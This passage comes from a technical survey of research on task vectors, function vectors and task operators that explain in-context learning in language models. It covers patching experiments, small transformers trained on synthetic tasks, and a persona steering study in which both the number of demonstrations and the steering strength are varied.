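Two-way tasks are artificial, and task vectors mostly fail in other ways on more ordinary tasks. Tikhonov and colleagues built their 3,096 tasks from Alpaca, a collection of written instructions with sample answers. They used a language model to keep only the instructions that allowed at least 30 different inputs with checkable answers. The same model and a larger one then wrote 30 input-output pairs for each. They extracted each vector from six demonstrations and a dummy query, with ten repetitions per task. For Llama-3-8B, the average correctness score peaked below 3 out of 10, at about layer 15 of 32.

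The vectors did well on tasks with a single step. They made the model translate a sentence into French, classify "World Cup football results" as sports, and turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water." They failed on tasks with several steps. Asked to categorise "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model listed the three words in different orders when given the vector, but labelled them as a fruit, a writing instrument and an animal when given demonstrations. On a task that required the part of speech of every word, the model with the vector repeated the sentence. Qwen-3-8B showed the same pattern.

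These failures could mean that the vector lacks some of the information, or that the model can't use information the vector contains. To investigate, Tikhonov and colleagues had Llama convert descriptions of cars into a fixed format, such as {"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}. They ran the model on a new description without demonstrations. At each output step, they replaced the current hidden state at layer 15 with one from the output of a demonstration, trying each position in that output in turn.

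In the paper's example, there were four steps where the model went wrong on its own and replacing a hidden state corrected it. At each of these steps, only the hidden state from the matching position worked. The state at the comma after the colour made the model continue with "city", while the state at the comma after the city made it continue with "model". The two commas are the same token, so the difference must come from their context. At steps where the model was already correct without a replacement, such as closing a quotation, states from several positions often worked.

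This is good evidence that the model forms separate vectors for the parts of this task, but weaker evidence that the arrow's vector lacks information about the later parts. The arrow's hidden state is suited to starting an answer, so it may fail at a comma even if it contains that information. A stronger test would patch only the arrow, since later tokens can still attend to the patched state, and record the first field that the model gets wrong.

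Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) came closer to this test in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* by scoring each part of a longer answer. They studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion weights. One vector could support answers with several items, but its influence faded when successive items required different tasks. Single vectors also did poorly on two much shorter tasks, counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words, where they reached less than half of the few-shot accuracy on all three models with 32 demonstrations.

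Counting may not transfer because it requires the model to keep track of several items. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may never condense this process into one hidden state, or that transplanting the state may not restart the process. They also found that a simple classifier could identify the task from hidden states throughout the prompt, even though few of those states made the model do the task when transplanted.

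The parts of a task can be in different layers as well as at different tokens. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (2025) studied tasks that combine two steps. It blocked the model's attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards, and varied that layer. When the block started at later layers, the model first became better at giving the result of the first step, and then gave the final answer more often instead. The paper also found vectors for the individual steps at the last token. For such tasks, a patch at one layer may come too late for one step or too early for the other.

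Some tasks have no separate steps but require the model to compare demonstrations. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues studied a categorisation task whose rule the model can infer only from several examples together. They patched the hidden states at all the answers in the demonstrations instead of the hidden state at the end of the prompt. This worked better than a single task vector, even one averaged over the whole dataset. On a knowledge task, these local vectors were most effective in earlier layers and seemed to merge into one vector later, but they did not merge on the categorisation task.

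### Vectors trained on correct answers

An extracted vector may fail because of how it was extracted, even if one vector can hold the task. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang and colleagues avoid extraction by training the vector on correct answers. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on seven datasets. With eight demonstrations in the prompt, the model scored slightly under 80%.

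| Where the vector is added | Hidden-state vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Last token of a prompt with eight demonstrations | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

The first row somewhat exaggerates the advantage because the researchers used the same layer for every method rather than the best layer for each. But it still shows that one vector in one place can raise accuracy above the few-shot level, so a single vector has enough capacity for these tasks.

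Yang and colleagues trained a vector on one dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, then added it while testing the model on a different dataset for the same task. Both datasets used the answers "true" and "false". Accuracy on the second was 46%, about what guessing would give. On five other tasks with different answers, it was at most 1.3%. The vector evidently conveyed which words to answer with, but little that helped the model choose between them on a new dataset.

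Their analysis of film reviews leads to a similar conclusion. They found that later layers transform the added vector $\theta$ in a nearly linear way, so a single matrix $M$ can approximate its effect on the final hidden state:

$$h_{\text{final, with vector}} - h_{\text{final, without}} \approx M\theta$$

They used this matrix to construct a vector meant to raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative". At most layers, it worked about as well as the trained vector. Raising both scores doesn't distinguish a good review from a bad one, so the model must already have been able to judge the reviews. On this task, the trained vector seems to have the same effect as task recognition.

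The linear approximation also helps explain why some vectors are unreadable. The matrix $M$ combines a rotation with a stretch. When the researchers read vectors trained for early layers through the logit lens, they got irrelevant words, but after applying the rotation they got words related to the task. Vectors for late layers needed little rotation. An unreadable vector from an early layer may therefore need only the processing that the model's later layers normally do.

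Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, train two vectors for each task and add them to the tokens' starting vectors, before the first layer. They add one at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer, and the other to the remaining tokens, including the query. On the 18 tasks that Hendel and colleagues used, the two vectors did better than 15 demonstrations in the prompt. However, training used up to 256 labelled queries per task, which provided far more information than the prompted model had. Ding and colleagues conclude that the vectors mostly bring out answers the model already holds, with one setting the form of the answer and the other adding evidence from the query.

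A researcher can limit how much new information training puts into a vector. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with each attention head's average output on few-shot prompts. They train only the weights used to sum these outputs within each layer. For GPT-J this means 448 adjustable numbers, compared with 4,096 for a freely trained vector. Training can emphasise or suppress what the heads produced, but can't add a direction that none of their outputs contain. It still uses the correct answers, so it may give a useful head more weight than the model does.

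### Maps that depend on the query

The methods so far add the same vector whatever the query is. Kwon and colleagues instead compute a different vector for each query. They want the model's output probabilities to match those it gives after demonstrations, and they pursue this by matching the final hidden states. For a set of queries without labels, they record the zero-shot state $h_{zs}$ and the few-shot state $h_{icl}$. They then use ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large entries, to fit a matrix $A$ such that

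$$A\,h_{zs}(x) \approx h_{icl}(x) - h_{zs}(x)$$

For a new query, they add $A\,h_{zs}(x)$ to the zero-shot state.

The earlier swap shows why this can help. Turning (1, 0) into (0, 1) requires a change of (−1, 1), and turning (0, 1) into (1, 0) requires a change of (1, −1). The average change is zero, so adding the same vector to both states can't swap them. A matrix can produce both changes:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

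If a task vector shifts every hidden state by the same amount, it should therefore also fail on two-way tasks, whether or not the theory of blended demonstrations is true.

On eight classification datasets and five models, the fitted map raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods. The map has a much larger capacity than a vector, since its matrix has almost 17 million entries when hidden states have 4,096 numbers. It also acts after the last layer, so it can reproduce the result of in-context learning without replicating any of the steps.

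### The task operator

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, work inside the attention heads instead. A head gives each token $i$ a score $s_i$ and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors $v_i$:

$$u = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i e^{s_i} v_i, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{s_i}$$

Let $C$ be the tokens in the demonstrations, and $Z'$ the part of $Z$ that comes from all other tokens. If the head ignored the demonstrations, its output would be

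$$u' = \frac{1}{Z'}\sum_{i \notin C} e^{s_i} v_i$$

Splitting the original sum into two parts gives

$$u = \frac{Z'}{Z}\,u' + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i \in C} e^{s_i} v_i = w\,u' + b$$

The number $w$ is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt, and the vector $b$ is what the head copies from the demonstrations. Adding a task vector to a hidden state provides a counterpart to $b$ but not to $w$.

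For example, suppose two demonstration tokens have exponentiated scores of 2 and 1 and values of 6 and 3, and the only other token has an exponentiated score of 1 and a value of 4. The head's output is (12 + 3 + 4)/4 = 4.75. Without the demonstrations it would be 4. Here $w$ is 1/4 and $b$ is 15/4, so multiplying the output without demonstrations by $w$ and adding $b$ gives 1/4 × 4 + 15/4 = 4.75.

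The identity holds for every prompt, including one that contains no task, so by itself it is not evidence about in-context learning. The same is true of the weight changes that Dherin and colleagues derived, which differ for each query. The empirical question is whether one set of values for $w$ and $b$ works for new queries. Xiong and colleagues average $w$ and $b$ over 32 queries, with eight demonstrations in the prompt. They compute these averages for every head at each position in the prompt's template, with further averages for the query's words and the answer's tokens. They then run the model without demonstrations and replace each head's output $u'$ with $wu' + b$. They call the complete set of values a task operator.

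The table shows the recovered shares on Qwen3-8B, calculated from the reported accuracies. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and MATH500 consists of competition problems.

| Task | Zero-shot accuracy | Few-shot accuracy | Share, single hidden state | Share, function vector | Share, task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0% | 68.8% | 72% | 53% | 98% |
| Linguistic tasks | 0% | 82.8% | 78% | 65% | 91% |
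| Reverse a sequence | 0% | 67.2% | 14% | 31% | 90% |
| Remove duplicates | 0% | 76.6% | 12% | 74% | 86% |
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 90.8% | 47% | 15% | 62% |
| MATH500 | 19.0% | 61.2% | 17% | 8% | 75% |

On GSM8K, for example, the demonstrations raised accuracy by 32 points. The hidden state raised it from 58.8% to 73.7%, which is 47% of that gain, and the operator raised it to 78.6%, which is 62%.

A single hidden state holds most of what matters for translation but very little of what matters for reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. A function vector, which is also a single vector, recovers 74% on removing duplicates. Over ten random sets of other demonstrations, it averaged 55.8% accuracy, compared with 6.9% for the hidden state and 63.9% for the operator. A single vector can therefore work for this task, even though the hidden state fails.

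Eight examples are unlikely to teach a model much competition mathematics, so the rise from 19% to 61% on the mathematics problems probably reflects how the model sets out its work and its answer. The scoring would reward this because it requires an exact match with the reference answer. The operator's 75% share of the gain may therefore mostly reflect this change in presentation.

The operator also stores far more than a task vector does. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 4,096 numbers each, so $b$ alone has about 147,000 numbers per position. If a larger intervention works better, that result alone is not enough to tell whether the benefit comes from its size, the scaling by $w$, or the positions it covers.

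### What the ablation can show

Xiong and colleagues tried to separate these factors on the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Version of the operator | Translation | Reverse | Remove duplicates | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 67.2% | 39.1% | 17.2% | 86.2% |
| Template and query | 66.4% | 18.0% | 2.3% | 77.3% |
| Template and answer | 67.2% | 8.6% | 10.9% | 85.4% |
| Template only | 67.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 79.6% |
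| Template only, scaling part | 0% | 0% | 0% | 79.8% |
| Template only, additive part | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |
| No operator | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74.5% |

In the upper rows, inserting the operator at the template is enough for translation, but reversing a sequence also requires it at the words of the query and the tokens of the model's answer. A vector inserted only at the last token of the prompt misses these positions.

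Xiong and colleagues conclude from the lower rows that the additive part is not enough without the scaling. This holds for their operator, but not for added vectors in general. On the same model, a function vector, which is purely additive, made the model convert letters to uppercase with 94.5% accuracy, while the additive part of the operator alone scored 0% on that task. With the additive part alone, the model scored 34.9% on GSM8K, less than half its score with no operator. The additive part must therefore have disrupted the model, and a disrupted model can score zero even if the vector contains the right information.

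The additive version is likely to cause disruption because it leaves out the scaling and replaces $b$ with the average of $u - u'$. Suppose that $w$ is 1/4 and $b$ is 3.75, as before, and that $u'$ is 4 for one query and 8 for another. The correct outputs are 4.75 and 5.75. The average of $u - u'$ is −0.75, so the additive version gives 3.25 and 7.25. The average output is right, but the difference between the two outputs is four times too large. The same kind of error occurs in every head and every layer, and the errors carry over from each layer to the next. A fairer test of addition would use fewer layers and tune the strength, as studies of function vectors do.

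### What the model does and what it can be made to do

Finding a vector through training that makes a model do a task shows that the later layers can produce the right answers from that vector and the query, but not that the model forms such a vector when it reads demonstrations. Yang and colleagues train their vectors without few-shot prompts. The trained vectors work at the fourth token, where extracted vectors are almost useless, and they also do better than real demonstrations. A vector that holds more information than the demonstrations supplied can't measure what the model learned from them.

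When a replacement is used as evidence about the model's own mechanism, the source of its values therefore matters more than its accuracy. Trained vectors are learned from correct answers. Kwon and colleagues fit their map to few-shot hidden states, which reflect both the model's successes and its mistakes. A task operator's values come directly from the attention heads during a few-shot run, without being adjusted to give correct answers.

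One check is whether the operator also fails to help on tasks where the demonstrations don't help. On MATH500, demonstrations raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B only from 27.6% to 28.8%, and accuracy with the operator was 25.4%. This is consistent with the operator copying the demonstrations' effect, whereas a method trained on correct answers might have improved the score. A stricter check would be whether the operator produces the same wrong answers as the few-shot prompt on individual problems. But even a perfect copy wouldn't show whether the model gathers what it learned in one place, because the operator reproduces what the heads do throughout the network.

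Trained vectors are more useful for finding out why an extracted vector fails. In the case swap, the extracted vector might fail because later layers can't apply a two-way rule from a single vector, as the rank-one theory implies, or because the demonstrations never put such a rule into the arrow's hidden state. A researcher could train a vector for the swap at the same token and layer, then test it on letters left out of training. If it worked, that would show that the later layers could apply the rule and that the problem was in the extracted vector. If training failed repeatedly from different starting points, while the same procedure succeeded for each direction separately, the rank-one theory would have much better support than it has now.

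## Checking the method on small models whose tasks are known

Nobody has a list of the tasks in a language model's training text, so when a vector makes Llama produce antonyms, researchers can't be certain whether the model recognised the task from training or learned it from the prompt. They also can't calculate what an ideal learner would have predicted from the same demonstrations. Some researchers therefore train small transformers on artificial tasks. They then know every task the model has seen, can compute the best possible prediction for any prompt, and can retrain the model with one condition changed.

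### Learning to tell tasks apart

In *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), Han, Song and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 16 inputs, only four of which affect the output. The relevant inputs always form one of four fixed groups, but their weights are new in each prompt. A model that identifies the group has only four weights to estimate, so its error can approach zero after about four demonstrations, whereas a model that doesn't may need 16. The error curve therefore shows which method the model is using.

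Early in training, the error resembled that of regression on all 16 inputs, and the hidden states for different groups overlapped at layer 5. One group then separated from the other three, and the model began to use the more efficient method. By the end, all four groups had separated and the error was close to the optimum.

Han and colleagues also replaced the layer-5 activations for one prompt with the average activations for a group. In the fully trained model, the average for the correct group reduced the error, and the average for any other group raised it considerably. Partway through training, when three groups still shared a cluster, swapping their averages raised the error only slightly. The model therefore learned to separate the groups and to use the separation at about the same time, which is unsurprising because separating the groups reduces the error only if later layers use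 the separation.

The average activations identify the group but not the weights, because the weights differ between prompts and average out. The vector in this experiment therefore captures task recognition. The model still has to do the task learning, by estimating the weights from the demonstrations, which stay in the prompt.

Training on a different mixture of tasks produced no separate vectors. Han and colleagues trained a model on four types of regression: linear, sparse linear, quadratic, and one that fits a line with a bend. The model learned all but the quadratic type, yet the hidden states for the different types overlapped heavily. The researchers then removed attention heads one at a time and found that the three learned types relied on many of the same heads. When one method works for several tasks, a model gains little by distinguishing them, so it can learn well from demonstrations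 without forming a distinct vector for each task.

### When a vector forms, and when it does not

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, applied a version of Hendel's patching method to small models. Their main model has three layers and learns linear functions that each have six weights. Each prompt begins with a placeholder token, followed by alternating inputs and outputs. They took the hidden state at the last output and patched it in at the placeholder of a prompt with a new input but no examples. This hidden state is computed before any query appears, so it can't contain a query's answer and the method needs no dummy query.

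The patched model had a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. The researchers had drawn the weights at random around six centres. The spread they report implies that a vector conveying only the right centre would leave an error of at least 0.375, so the actual vector must have contained information about the particular weights. This is evidence that a vector can carry a newly learned mapping, but the result required 50 prompts with the same weights. With a single prompt, the patched model did no better than guessing.

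The vector was also fragile:

- **Depth.** It was clearest in models with three to five layers. Ordinary eight-layer models did well with demonstrations, but their vectors were nearly useless on all the tasks tested.
- **Number of demonstrations.** In some models it was clearest after about four demonstrations and then faded as more were added.
- **Size of the hidden states.** Larger hidden states weakened the vector for regression but strengthened it for a task with discrete tokens, which was to multiply a number by 1, 2 or 3 and add 0, 1 or 2.
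- **Prompt format.** When the researchers put an arrow between each input and output, as Hendel and colleagues do, none of four extraction methods found a usable vector.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a larger model can approximate the regression solution directly, without storing the weights. They also suggest that language models summarise the task at the arrow because they learned what the arrow means from ordinary text, whereas in a small model it is only an extra token. That can't be the whole explanation, because the linear-attention models in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* form task vectors with three-token demonstrations.

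To make a vector form in a chosen place, Yang and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),\, y_{i+1}\big) + \ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}}; \tau_i),\, y_{\text{test}}\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual error on the next output after $i$ demonstrations. The second is the error on a separate query when the model $M$ is given only that query and the vector $\tau_i$, which is the model's hidden state at a chosen layer after those demonstrations. With this loss, vectors from the middle or later layers of an eight-layer model worked almost as well as the demonstrations, and accuracy with demonstrations stayed about the same.

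The extra term also made some models more robust. For example, they adapted better when the rule changed partway through a prompt. However, the regression model did worse than usual when the inputs or weights were much larger than in training.

Two models can therefore learn equally well from demonstrations even though only one has a usable task vector. The forced vectors show that a single vector is sufficient for these tasks, but it isn't necessary, because the ordinary eight-layer models learn them without a usable one.

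### How the number of training tasks changes the mechanism

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that the same small transformer forms a task vector or an induction head depending on how many tasks it trains on. Their tasks are Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before it. Each chain has ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers randomly drew a fixed set of $K$ chains and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states. Each pair of neighbouring states serves as a demonstration, and the current state as the query.

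There are two ideal strategies. A memorising predictor knows the $K$ training chains, infers which one produced the sequence $S$, and uses that chain's table $T^{(k)}$. The probability that state $b$ follows the current state $a$ is then

$$p(b \mid a, S) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid S)\; T^{(k)}_{a \to b}$$

A generalising predictor knows only how the chains were drawn, so it has to rely on counts from the sequence:

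$$p(b \mid a, S) = \frac{m_{ab} + 1}{m_a + 10}$$

where $m_{ab}$ is the number of times $b$ has followed $a$, and $m_a$ is the number of times any state has followed $a$. Each strategy also has a cruder version that looks only at how often each state occurs and ignores the order.

In an invented example with two states, suppose the model has trained on two chains. One switches state 90% of the time and the other switches 50% of the time. After the sequence "ababa", the four predictors give different probabilities for "b":

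| Strategy | Evidence used | Probability of "b" |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | How often each state occurs | 0.43 |
| Memorising | How often each state occurs | 0.70 |
| Generalising | Transitions | 0.75 |
| Memorising | Transitions | 0.87 |

Gibson and colleagues compared the transformer's output with all four predictors throughout training. Every model began by predicting from the frequencies of the states. What happened next depended on $K$:

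- **Fewer than about 94 chains.** The model went on to memorise, first using frequencies and then transitions. It did badly on chains outside the training set.
- **Between about 94 and 7,000.** The model suddenly learned to generalise from transitions, but with enough further training it switched to memorising.
- **More than about 7,000.** The model should keep generalising indefinitely.

The upper threshold is an extrapolation from how much longer memorising took as $K$ increased. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains the models memorised gave about 5,000.

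The generalising models use an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what came next. So they don't form a fixed summary of the task that could be transplanted.

The memorising models do form such a summary. The first feed-forward network turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda$, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence. The second feed-forward network, $\psi$, then combines the average with the current state:

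$$\varphi = \frac{\lambda(s_0, s_1) + \lambda(s_1, s_2) + \dots + \lambda(s_{n-1}, s_n)}{n}, \qquad \hat{p} = \psi(s_n, \varphi)$$

Here $s_n$ is the current state, $\varphi$ is the task vector and $\hat{p}$ is the predicted distribution. The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear, because if it only added a vector for each of the two states, the average would reflect how often the states occur but not which state follows which.

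The lower threshold seems to come from competition between memorisation and an induction head during training. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but an induction head takes about the same time to form. Whichever becomes useful first reduces the error that would have trained the other. Gibson and colleagues tested this by slowing the part of training that produces the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the model the identity of each chain, raised the threshold about tenfold.

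The upper threshold appears to depend on capacity. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second feed-forward network lowered the threshold by a factor of about ten, while changing the depth of the first made little difference. Storing thousands of transition tables and retrieving the right one is therefore harder than identifying the chain.

### Comparing a patched model with the exact Bayesian prediction

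If $\varphi$ represents the chain, a model given the vector from one sequence and the current state from another should apply the first sequence's chain to the second sequence's state. In the two-state example, take the vector from "ababa" and insert it while the model reads "aabb". There are three possible results:

| What the model does | Probability that "a" follows "aabb" |
|---|---|
| Ignores the vector | 0.53 |
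| Copies the prediction made after "ababa" | 0.13 |
| Infers the chain from "ababa" and applies it to the current "b" | 0.87 |

Gibson and colleagues ran this test on a transformer trained on 128 chains. They stored the second attention layer's output for one batch of sequences and used it to replace that layer's output for another batch. They compared the model's predicted distribution with those of exact Bayesian predictors. The patched model closely resembled the predictor that infers the chain from the sequence in the first batch and takes the current state from the sequence in the second. The same was true when they swapped the batches.

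This is a stricter test than checking whether the top answer is correct, because it compares the whole distribution with a known ideal. It also rules out the possibility that the vector just contains an answer from the first sequence. Only a feed-forward network remains after the patch, so the model can't attend to the second sequence again, as a language model can through its later attention heads.

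The test gives less evidence about how the model handles uncertainty. By a rough calculation, each transition multiplies the odds of the true chain over any one other chain by about 2.5 on average, so the right chain out of 128 should usually be clear within 20 states or so. The comparison averages over sequences that can be much longer, so a model that picked the most likely chain would also score well. Restricting the comparison to the first few states would show whether the vector reflects the exact probabilities.

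Gibson and colleagues also tested whether the vector represents the probabilities of the training chains or a compressed record of the transitions in the sequence. They trained linear decoders to recover each kind of information, and compared the results with those from vectors optimised for one purpose or the other. When $K$ was small enough for the size of the hidden state, the transformer's vector identified the chain better than a vector optimised to record transitions. It never recorded transitions better than a vector optimised to identify the chain. This supports the Bayesian account for the memorising models, since the vector contains the information needed to recognise a familiar chain and little else.

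But a task vector can also support generalisation. When the researchers forced the second attention layer to average evenly, which prevents an induction head from forming, models trained on many chains still learned to predict unfamiliar ones. These models needed hidden states with about 100 numbers or more, enough to hold all 10 × 10 transition probabilities. With few training chains, a simplified version of the model memorised them even when its vector was that large. Finding a task vector therefore doesn't show whether a model recognises tasks or learns them.

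*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar two-stage process in small models trained on sequences of the form ABA or ABB. Some attention heads represent the rule regardless of which tokens fill the pattern, and a later operation uses the rule to select the right token from the query. There are only two rules, so this setting also favours task recognition.

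### Taking the predictions to pretrained models

Han and colleagues tested whether pretrained models also do better on tasks that their hidden states distinguish more clearly. They measured how clearly the hidden states distinguish tasks with a score called task decodability. For each task, they collected 100 hidden states from the token just before the answer. They guessed the task behind each hidden state by a majority vote of its ten nearest neighbours. The score is the share of correct guesses at the best layer.

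The experiments used two families of tasks. In one, the model had to find the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, and in the other, it had to apply a logical operation such as AND or XOR to two five-digit binary numbers. Each family also had a "null" task with random answers. Tasks in a family have similar inputs, so differences in input vocabulary can't produce the clusters, although they might have in Hendel's experiment.

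In Llama 3.1 8B, tasks with higher decodability generally had higher few-shot accuracy. The relationship also held in Llama 3.1 70B, three Gemma-2 models and Mamba 8B, which isn't a transformer. Across OLMo-7B's public training checkpoints, decodability and accuracy rose together, though more gradually than in the small model.

The outputs still differ between tasks, which weakens the evidence for the logical operations. If the input digits are random, a quarter of the output digits are ones under AND and NOR, three-quarters under OR and NAND, and half under XOR, XNOR and the null task. If the hidden states encoded only this proportion, the seven tasks would fall into three groups and the average decodability would be about 0.43. Llama's average with four demonstrations was 0.43. The match may be a coincidence, since the score varied between operations, but encoding only the proportion would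 also explain why XOR and XNOR were the operations that overlapped with the null task.

Han and colleagues tested whether better decodability causes better performance by fine-tuning either the first or the last ten layers of Llama and, separately, by adding a prompt meant to make the task clearer.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Parts of speech, decodability | Parts of speech, accuracy | Logical operations, decodability | Logical operations, accuracy |
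|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| First ten layers tuned | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Last ten layers tuned | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Added prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Tuning the early layers worked best, as one would expect if those layers identify the task. But tuning the late layers raised accuracy on logical operations by 40 points without changing decodability. The added prompt made parts of speech almost perfectly decodable and raised accuracy by only 9 points. Evidently, a model's ability to identify a task can vary separately from its ability to perform it. Decodability helps show which ability is lacking, but it doesn't replace measuring accuracy.

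### A subspace for the task, or for the answer?

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start with a mathematical model and test its prediction on Llama-3-8B. They assume that the tasks in a family differ in only a few ways. In a regression problem with $d$ inputs, the weights are $w = U\beta$, where the $r$ columns of $U$ are fixed directions and only the $r$ numbers in $\beta$ change between tasks. If $d$ is 1,000 and $r$ is 3, a learner needs to estimate only three numbers rather than a thousand.

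They prove a version of this for ridge regression. The proof separates each input into a part $z = U^\top x$ that affects the output and a part that doesn't. Solving the regression equations for the two parts gives

$$f(x) = z^\top\hat{\beta} + \Delta(x)$$

Here $\hat{\beta}$ is the ridge estimate that uses only the relevant part, and $\Delta(x)$ is an error from chance correlations between the two parts in the demonstrations. If the parts are independent, the error in $\hat{\beta}$ depends on $r$ rather than $d$, and $\Delta(x)$ shrinks as demonstrations are added. The theorem suggests that a transformer might keep its information about the task in a small subspace of the hidden state. But it is about ridge regression, and Tang and colleagues say that it doesn't prove how a transformer works.

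They looked for one at layer 30 of Llama's 32 layers, using 34 factual relations such as country to capital. With 12 demonstrations, accuracy was 66.0% on correct prompts and 40.0% on corrupted ones. They then patched parts of the query's hidden state from the correct run into the corrupted run:

| What they patched | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
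| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

In a related test, researchers patched in information from a run with a different relation. The model followed the new relation 58.8% of the time when they patched the learned subspace, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size. Patching gave similar results in Qwen2.5-7B with 45 dimensions.

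The subspace clearly matters for the output, but it may contain the answer rather than the task. Tang and colleagues found it by looking for the directions in the hidden state that vary most closely with the output-layer vectors of the correct answers. They also patched between runs with the same query, only two layers before the end. If the hidden state in the correct run already encoded "Paris", the patch could have transferred that answer. The swaps between relations have the same problem, because both runs concern the same entity. A dummy query would help distinguish these explanations. If a patch from a prompt about Japan made the model answer "Tokyo" to a query about France, the subspace would contain the answer.

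### What limits the inference to language models

Experiments on small models show that each of the competing accounts can be right under different training conditions. A transformer trained repeatedly on a few dozen chains approximates Bayesian inference over those chains and stores the result in a vector. When trained on thousands of chains, the same transformer matches patterns with an induction head. Yang and colleagues' shallow regression models store something about the learned weights. This is consistent with the gradient-descent account but doesn't show that the models found the weights by gradient descent.

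It isn't clear which of these conditions resembles the training of a language model. Ordinary text contains a very large number of tasks, which would favour generalisation, but a large model can also store far more than a two-layer transformer with 64 numbers per hidden state. The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 have no direct counterpart in language models. Tasks in text also vary widely in frequency, whereas Gibson and colleagues sampled their chains equally often. A single model might therefore store a vector for a common task, such as naming capitals, and rely on matching for an invented code. Tasks in text also overlap, and Han and colleagues found that groups with some inputs in common never fully separated, even in a small model.

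Shen and colleagues' objection to the regression studies also applies here, because most of these models are trained almost entirely on the kind of sequence used to test them. Some of the results don't carry over to larger models. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, task vectors disappeared in deeper models and in prompts with arrows, but Hendel and colleagues found task vectors at the arrows in prompts given to models with 28 layers or more.

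## Comparing the effect of steering with the effect of more examples

Gibson and colleagues calculated exact Bayesian predictions for their small transformers. Researchers can't do this for a pretrained model, but they can still check whether its behaviour has the shape a theory predicts. Most experiments with task vectors insert a vector at one strength into a prompt with a fixed number of demonstrations. Varying both the strength and the number of demonstrations gives a grid of results, and different theories predict different patterns across it.

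### The persona experiment

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues measured such a grid for five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. The model reads a statement and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say something like it. Each demonstration is one of these questions with the answer that fits the persona. The researchers chose personas that the models rarely adopt unprompted but adopt almost completely within 128 demonstrations. The fitting answer is "Yes" for half of the statements, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would not raise the average.

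To make a steering vector, they averaged the hidden states for questions followed by the persona's answer and subtracted the average for questions followed by the other answer. They added the vector at the layer where steering worked best (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). They tested 25 different numbers of demonstrations, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10, with 100 random prompts for each combination. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and ran a further test on Llama-3.1-70B.

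### A formula for both effects

If $p$ is the probability of the persona's answer, $N$ the number of demonstrations and $m$ the steering strength, the proposed formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The left side is the log-odds of the persona. On the right, $b$ is the log prior odds, before any demonstrations or steering, and the last term is the evidence from the demonstrations. Under Bayes' rule, equally informative demonstrations would each add the same amount, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0$. The exponent allows for diminishing returns, which earlier studies had observed in language models. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, 16 demonstrations supply only four times as much evidence as one.

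The steering term is based on the assumption that the log-odds of a concept are a linear function of the hidden state. Adding $m$ times a vector then shifts the log-odds by an amount proportional to $m$, whatever the prompt contains. Changing the prior odds also shifts the log-odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the evidence, so Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the prior.

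In the earlier antonym example, the prior probability was 0.02 and each demonstration multiplied the odds by 20. Suppose the same numbers apply to a persona and steering also multiplies the odds by 20, which adds about 3.0 to the log-odds. Steering in the opposite direction divides the odds by 20.

| Demonstrations | Steering away from the persona | No steering | Steering towards the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
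| 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

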